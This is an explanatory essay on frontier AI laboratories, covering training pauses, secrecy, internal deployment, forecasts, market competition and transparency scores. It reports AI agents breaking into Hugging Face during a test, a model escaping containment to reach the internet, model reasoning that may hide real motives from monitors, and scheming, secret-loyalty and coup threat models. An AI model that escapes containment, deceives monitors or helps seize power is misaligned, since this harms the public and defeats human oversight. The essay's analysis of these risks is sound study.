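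A pause in AI development would be hard to verify. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that companies have a strong incentive to cheat secretly because whoever continues during a pause may take the lead. The journalist 龙 quoted the passage in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. There are also plenty of chips for others to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

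The companies did not behave quite as the example predicts. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic said that month that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Sam Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. The example leaves out the damage a dangerous model can do to the company training it, which gives even a distrustful company a reason to stop.

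### Why they publish less

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told his co-founders in an email that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He reasoned that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing openly would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought the "Open" in OpenAI meant sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, not sharing the science, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Elon Musk, one of the co-founders, agreed.

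OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it chose a document that helped its case. But Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy in the email years before OpenAI had a product to protect. The email is also embarrassing, since recruits and the public had heard only about OpenAI's openness. The company was more candid in its 2018 Charter, which warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

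Misuse and competition are different reasons for secrecy, but the companies often treat them as one. A method for making a pathogen is dangerous in the hands of any malicious person, while a more efficient training method mainly helps other AI companies. Anthropic argued in *Core Views* that publishing such training methods is also dangerous, because it would speed up the whole field. That argument is reasonable if the race is as risky as the companies believe, but a company protecting its profits would also want to believe it.

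This kind of secrecy deprives the public of evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers mostly have to take them on trust.

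The companies barely cite safety as a reason for keeping some figures secret. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret because of competition, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, admitted that disclosing Anthropic's figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep quiet about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said much the same in November when he published his company's loss figures. Mowshowitz then urged Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to follow, and within a week it did.

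### What the companies have given up for safety

OpenAI's pauses are the most visible sacrifices so far. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run when it announced the pause on 18 August. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If staff cannot establish within thirty minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

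This money may not buy enough safety. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research, some of it by Anthropic, in which such reasoning did not always match the model's real motives. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November,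 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Both pauses followed security failures, and a company whose agents have just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop. The pauses are therefore fairly weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice much for safety alone. The permanent monitoring cost is better evidence, because OpenAI keeps paying it after the press coverage ends.

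Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). The company says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead, for example. But the company could continue its other research in the meantime, and outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun.

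Critics see self-interest in all this. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A stock analyst quoted by 龙 took Anthropic's message to be that everyone else should stop and let it lead. OpenAI was under commercial pressure too. According to Siddiqui, it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause may therefore have hurt it less than it would have when demand was lower.

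The companies can reply that a convenient argument may still be true, and that some of their proposals would hurt them. McCandlish, for example, wants regulation to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's current threshold, and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The business scholar Ethan Mollick offered a more modest defence, which 龙 also reported. He said a laboratory's statement can have several motives at once, because the laboratory contains marketers and lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who sincerely fear the future.

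Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine. He mainly objected to letting the industry police itself, and his objection still applies despite the costs above, because in each case the company decided for itself when to stop and how long to wait.

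## The case that the laboratories hold dangerous power without oversight

Karpf's complaint that the companies police themselves is central to another critique, made mostly by AI safety researchers and former laboratory staff. Unlike Hao, they think the companies may be right about how powerful AI will become. They object that a handful of people would control it, and that nobody outside the companies could see what those people were doing.

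A laboratory has its strongest models to itself for some time before it releases them, and it uses them to help build the next ones faster. If the speed-up is large enough, the laboratory could pull far ahead of its rivals and of any government, and outsiders might not find out until it was too late to object.

### How a private model could become power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect this to become more common because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Some models might never be released. They also fear "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. A model that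 does the company's research could use that work to gain access and resources.

Fast research produces a dominant company only if one laboratory has something the others lack. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and a private model doubles A's pace. After six months, A has done a year's work at the old pace and B has done six months', so A's lead has grown to nine months. If B has an equally good private model, both have done a year's work and A is still ahead by only three months' work.

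*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a technical lead in AI could be used to gain political power. In a podcast interview about the paper, AXRP's *46* (2025), Davidson explains that anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. A head of state might openly order military AI to obey him personally. Developers might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it could pass the loyalty on to the models it helped build. Or a small group might have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Outsiders can't check a model for hidden loyalties if they aren't allowed to test it.

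*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument through a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps a powerful research model to itself. A few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do, and the spies steal it. After a leak reveals that a later model may be deceiving its makers, a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee carries on and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other it slows down and humanity survives, but a few people control the most powerful technology in history.

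Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, which hired him after he published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, called the forecast a "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his opinion isn't independent.

### What has happened so far

Companies use models that the public doesn't have. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI warned about its hacking ability, and the public knew about this because OpenAI chose to disclose it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system, though California's law is a partial exception.

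Outsiders' judgment of Anthropic's reports on its own research can depend heavily on what they see. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought that more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The two versions gave similar numbers, but the public one sounded much more certain, and only an evaluator with access to both could point this out.

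METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

There is also decent evidence that AI speeds up the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark result behind this as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, exaggerating its recent progress, or because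 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was guessing when it credited most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's lower estimate is that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.5.

No laboratory has gained a decisive lead so far. Amodei himself says the American laboratories are still only months apart, and the best downloadable models are not far behind. The companies have private models and faster research, but so far they have gained these advantages at about the same time.

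### Forecasts and their critics

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the forecasts behind *AI 2027* in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

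These forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model still gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now thinks had happened by November.

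The forecasters deserve credit for publishing misses like these, but the misses suggest that nobody should plan around a particular month. The biggest reason for their latest change was METR's report, which is heavily redacted, so critics of secrecy have to take their best new evidence largely on trust.

Some objections are mathematical. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. One version of the *AI 2027* forecast assumed that each doubling of this horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, then infinitely many doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, whatever the horizon was at the start. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that this assumption largely determined the forecast's result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*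 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that public models' horizons double about every 3.6 months. That is very fast, but it doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

Others expect bottlenecks. If coding takes a share s of research time and AI makes it k times faster, research becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast overall. When coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8, and even instant coding could only double it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's productivity figures with this kind of limit in mind, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The limit matters less as AI takes over the rest of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.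 There may still be one that research hasn't reached.

The step from faster research to political control is the most speculative. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt new technology slowly, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power. This is a good reply to stories in which a company takes over soon after an internal breakthrough, because even a brilliant model in a data centre has no soldiers under its command. It is a weaker reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about armies and ministries that have already handed work to AI. Governments would have to hand over that work first, though, and they could set conditions when they did.

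### The OpenAI Files

The danger of giving a few people such power depends partly on who they are. *The OpenAI Files* is a large collection of complaints about the people who run OpenAI. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it in June 2025, while the company was changing its legal structure. They say they took no money or help from OpenAI's competitors.

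The collection covers OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest. It describes the plan to remove the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI carried out later that year, and the restrictive agreements that departing employees had to sign. It also quotes Jan Leike, who led work on making AI behave as intended and said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

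News outlets had already reported much of this, as Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, and the compilers themselves describe the concerns as "publicly documented". The collection's quotations from Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two senior executives who doubted Altman, come from an article by Karen Hao, so they do not independently confirm her book. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) counts more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Many similar complaints are harder to dismiss than one, but the compilers were looking for broken promises, so their collection can't show how often OpenAI kept its promises.

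The two groups infer that commercial pressure has repeatedly defeated OpenAI's promises and that the company needs stronger outside checks. The Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, went further and stated as fact that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". The evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman is strong, because both Hagey and Hao reported it, but it doesn't show what he would do with much more powerful AI. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the company for its conflict-of-interest policies, though the request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

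### The argument for tighter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner shares many of these beliefs about AI but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. OpenAI dismissed him from its safety staff in April 2024, and two months later he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year. If so, a laboratory's training methods and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) would be among America's most important military secrets. Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were in effect giving those secrets to China. He has since started an investment fund that bets on rapid AI progress, so he now profits if investors believe him.

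Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, studied the problem more systematically in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but they judged that no company could reach it yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national-security agencies. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards.

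Real failures lay behind these warnings. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. In July the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives had told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. Neither incident is known to have included the theft of a frontier model's weights. Lifland and colleagues, who want much more openness, also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if a company trained one soon.

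### Who should be told what

The hacking of OpenAI would anger both camps, because the company failed to keep the intruder out and told the public too little. But their remedies can conflict. Nevo and colleagues recommend that fewer people have access to the weights. This would reduce the risk of leaks to spies, but it would also leave fewer people who might notice a hidden loyalty and object.

Much of this conflict disappears if "secrecy" is split up by subject and audience. The table is one possible division.

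| Information | What a rival or spy would gain | Who could be told |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Only staff who need them; inspectors can test the model on the company's machines |
| Training methods | A cheaper way to build a similar model | Staff, and cleared inspectors when a safety claim depends on them |
| What internal models can do and how much they speed up research | Mainly an idea of how far ahead the company is | Several public bodies and outside testers, with the main results published |
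| Who may use internal models, and what rules the models follow | Very little | Everyone, with usage records open to inspectors |

Stix and colleagues similarly propose that companies write a system card before they begin using a powerful model internally, and show it to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. One agency would probably not be enough if Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that a head of government might attempt a coup. Legislators, courts or independent auditors would then need some access too.

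METR's stay at Anthropic is an early version of such an arrangement, although the company invited METR and decided what to cut. The visit also showed that a division like the one in the table does not always hold, because evidence of how much faster the research has become can reveal how the company achieved this. METR said that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

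## The case that they are ordinary companies in a costly industry

Many economists and investors think frontier AI laboratories are like other companies whose product costs a great deal to develop and much less to supply to each extra customer. They think the early losses, the secrecy and the lobbying follow from that cost structure. Hao, the laboratories and their safety critics all think these companies are unlike any others.

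Some harsh critics of the industry also describe its companies as ordinary. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, wrote that both companies began as alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the usual market incentives. They still favor nationalizing the companies if markets reject them, so calling a company ordinary doesn't settle how a government should treat it.

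### High fixed costs

If a model costs $2 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer, the average cost per customer is $250 with 10 million customers and $70 with 100 million. A company in this position wants to grow quickly, even at a loss, because each new customer helps cover the development cost. But if a rival builds an equally good model, each company has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $50, and then neither recovers its $2 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

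Many older industries have also had to spend heavily before they could sell anything. A telecoms company has to lay its cables before anyone can make a call. Drug companies can spend more than a billion dollars on a medicine that costs pennies a pill to make, and a modern chip factory costs tens of billions. These industries also guard their methods and seek political influence. Chipmakers keep their manufacturing processes secret, the American drug industry spends more on lobbying than almost any other, and in the 1860s the people behind the Union Pacific railway sold cheap shares to congressmen. On this view, a chipmaker's motive for secrecy is enough to explain why an AI company hides its training methods.

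But the comparison is a poor argument for leaving the laboratories alone, because governments placed several of these industries under special laws. Congress began regulating American railways in 1887. Drug companies must show a regulator their trial results before selling a new medicine, whereas American AI companies can release a model without a regulator's approval. If the laboratories were regulated like drug companies, they would have fewer secrets.

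### How fast prices fall

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Downloadable models now cost about 90% less than closed models of similar quality.

Estimates of how much the price of a given level of performance falls each year vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a range from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports only a five- to tenfold fall, partly because it measures the cost of completing a whole test. A newer model may cost less per token but write far more reasoning before it answers, so this figure is probably closer to the change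 in what customers pay. At that rate, the price falls by between a third and nearly half every three months.

The best models have not become cheaper in this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on such tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices halved about every 13 months for the cheapest models but showed no clear trend for flagship models. Customers who are content with last year's quality pay less, while those who need the best may pay more than before. An economic model in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a similar split, in which users with little at stake adopt the cheap downloadable models and those with the most valuable work stay with premium ones.

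Falling prices don't prove that companies are competing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, and even a monopolist would probably cut its prices if its costs fell that fast. They also found a hint of competition. Closed models in the middle of the quality range suddenly became much cheaper while downloadable models of the same quality did not, and better technology alone would not easily explain the difference.

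### How close the rivals are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major downloadable model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap on the day of release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures show no sign that the closed models' lead is growing.

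Other measures put the followers further back. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The same gap also matters more when models improve faster. If they now improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lead is worth what a six-month lead used to be.

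Models that perform almost as well as the leading ones aren't always much cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched the model at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher on a widely used index. That is a much smaller discount than the usual 90%. But Moonshot set the price before it released the weights, and once anyone can download a model, other companies can run it and charge less.

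### Whether only a few companies can survive

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) accept that competition is fierce but doubt it will last. They worry that AI could become a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose the model in the earlier example costs $20 billion to develop instead of $2 billion, and that 100 million customers will each pay up to $300 a year. One company can survive because its average cost per customer is $250. Two companies that split the customers would each need $450 per customer. But if the number of customers also grows tenfold, two companies can each cover their costs at $90. The outcome depends on whether development costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra say this is unclear.

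Korinek and Vipra also share the safety critics' worry that the company with the best internal model will pull further ahead, but they call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and treat it as a problem of competition policy. On social media, each new user made the service more valuable to the others. They think this effect matters much less for AI, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

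So far the market has become less concentrated. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000, two equal companies score 5,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. That is a large improvement, but a market above 1,800 still counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines.

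Some of the evidence on competition probably makes customers look more willing to switch models than they are. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used data from OpenRouter, a service that developers choose partly because it lets them switch models easily. In an earlier draft, which also used data from Microsoft's cloud, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that most firms concentrated their use on a single model.

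In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to the worry about concentration. They say the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years, built the same line for very little and undercut the first company. They also argue that a follower loses little by using less compute, because models improve slowly as compute grows. In the original 2020 paper on scaling laws, a model trained with a tenth of the compute had a prediction error only about 12% higher, but small differences in that error can matter a great deal.

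Their claim that fixed costs are small relative to the market is weaker. Goldstein and Salib compare a training run of about $1 billion with about $5 billion for serving users and more than $10 billion of revenue. But the final training run is a small part of what a model costs to develop, and Anthropic, for example, spends more on research compute than on serving customers. Followers can skip much of this research by copying what works, which helps explain why they stay close, but somebody has to pay for it first. Goldstein and Salib partly accept this. They think a little market power may be useful, as patents are, because nobody would pay for an advance that every rival could copy at once.

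If the followers stay close, the leaders may struggle to make money from models alone. In *Up the Stack*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur studied six expensive industries, including railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2–4%. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that even with a 5% margin, AI companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover a projected $4–8 trillion of investment within five years. The upper revenue figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

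Narayanan and Kapur name two exceptions, cloud computing and advanced chipmaking. Cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced production. Narayanan and Kapur expect the laboratories to copy the cloud companies by selling finished products and "digital workers" that learn how a particular business runs. A customer could switch models in an afternoon, but might find it very hard to replace an AI worker that has absorbed years of its staff's knowledge. If so, today's competition between models is a poor guide to future competition, and any requirement that customers can take their data elsewhere should come before they depend on one supplier.

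Historians also disagree about why profits in these industries were thin. Narayanan and Kapur say their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecoms companies didn't keep more of the gains. If Kshirsagar is right, the laboratories could become very profitable where regulation is light. The economist Noah Smith had wondered whether AI would become an important but low-margin business, like airlines. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, on his blog Noahpinion, he still thinks this is possible but says the rise of coding agents has changed the outlook for competition and profit.

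### Comparing costs with other industries

People who see the laboratories as ordinary companies tend to answer environmental and labour critics by comparing the laboratories with other industries and weighing the harms against the benefits. For water, they might compare the litres consumed per dollar of sales at a data centre and at a paper mill in the same district. For data work, they might compare hourly pay with that at a call centre in the same city. A figure in the billions of litres is hard to judge without knowing how much other industries use and what people get in return.

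This is a reasonable method, but both sides can misuse it. A defender can divide a company's water use by its billions of queries and report a few drops per query, while a critic can quote the total. Both figures may be correct, but a town can't use either to judge whether its wells will run low in August. The comparison also fails if one industry reports withdrawals (all the water it takes) and the other reports only consumption (the water it doesn't return). It is also unfair to count AI's benefits across the whole world but its harms at a single site.

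Even a careful comparison of total costs and benefits may not show who bears the costs. Suppose a data centre gives its users $100 million of benefit a year and costs its neighbours $10 million a year in noise, dirtier air and higher bills. It passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the users could compensate the neighbours and still be better off. But if nobody compensates the neighbours, they lose $10 million a year. Hao's complaint that the same people always lose is about such uncompensated losses.

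Being ordinary is therefore not much of a defence. The coal, car and chemical industries all harmed outsiders in ways their prices did not reflect, and governments eventually had to act. Most economists would accept this and recommend the usual remedies, such as pollution limits, taxes, labour law and the right to sue. According to a review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the paper's argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI causes now, including lost jobs and environmental damage. Someone can think that no special theory is needed to explain AI companies and still want much stricter rules for them.

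### A product that helps to build its successor

Few ordinary companies describe their product the way Anthropic does. It expects its models to do more and more of the work of building the next ones, whereas a railway cannot design a better railway. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (2026), that people might soon build a system "smart enough to develop its own successor", which would transform the economy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that such a system could do enormous good but might also make it harder for humans to stay in control.

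Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's effects mostly lie outside the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) treats inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, early use, and the slower changes in organisations and law as separate steps. A laboratory that speeds up its research shortens only the first. They noted that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They also class electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

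Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near that point. That claim is much harder to defend now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In 2026 they still thought it highly implausible that one self-improving laboratory would make a sudden leap. Competition in the industry gives them some support, because faster research has not yet let any company pull well ahead of its rivals.

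OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which does not support another part of the argument, that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary safety rules would cover such accidents, as they do at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. But the rules for those laboratories allow inspections before there is any product to sell, which is close to what Stix and colleagues want for AI.

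## What the laboratories disclose, what they withhold, and whom it protects

Outside inspectors would matter less if the companies published more about themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, is the most systematic attempt to measure how much they publish. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large, general model that other products build on.

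### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover what happens after release. One question is whether the company has disclosed how much computing power the final training run used.

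Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled the other six reports, including those on Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its first score. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained nearly ten points, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

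The index measures how much companies disclose rather than how well they behave, and it gives every question equal weight. A company gets the same credit for publishing a log of changes to its model as for revealing the size of its training data.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
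| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies in that year's index | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5, and left out five companies that had scored somewhat above average in 2024. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49.

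The big laboratories did worse than those nine as a group, because large gains by IBM and a smaller firm called Writer offset losses elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Some of that decline must come from harder questions, because Wan and colleagues deliberately raised the standard. They wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 from the old list and kept only nine unchanged. Nobody can say how the companies would have scored on the old list in 2025.

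The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta had described how its Llama 2 model should and should not behave, but published no technical report for Llama 4. The index has not had a 2026 edition, so this evidence extends only to models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

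### The best-kept secrets

Companies are most secretive about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the possible points for disclosing its size, languages, subjects and availability to outsiders. They also said little about training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, which was Hao's complaint about GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less on the 34 questions about data, computing and other inputs.

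IBM scored all 34. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on how much a company wants it. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and its business customers want to know where a model's data came from. IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions, but a laboratory that has spent billions on research has much more to lose by doing so.

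A newer scorecard, *Silent Updates* (2026), ranks the companies differently. It examined what nine developers disclose about changes they make to a model after release. The developers averaged 44% of the possible points. Meta was again near the bottom, in last place, but OpenAI came first. OpenAI can evidently be fairly open with customers who depend on its models while revealing almost nothing about how it builds them.

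### Three decisions to hold back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI had nothing to sell yet, so the fear was probably sincere, though some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse. Two recent graduates built their own copy that August, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had overestimated the danger, but it checked its prediction and changed course.

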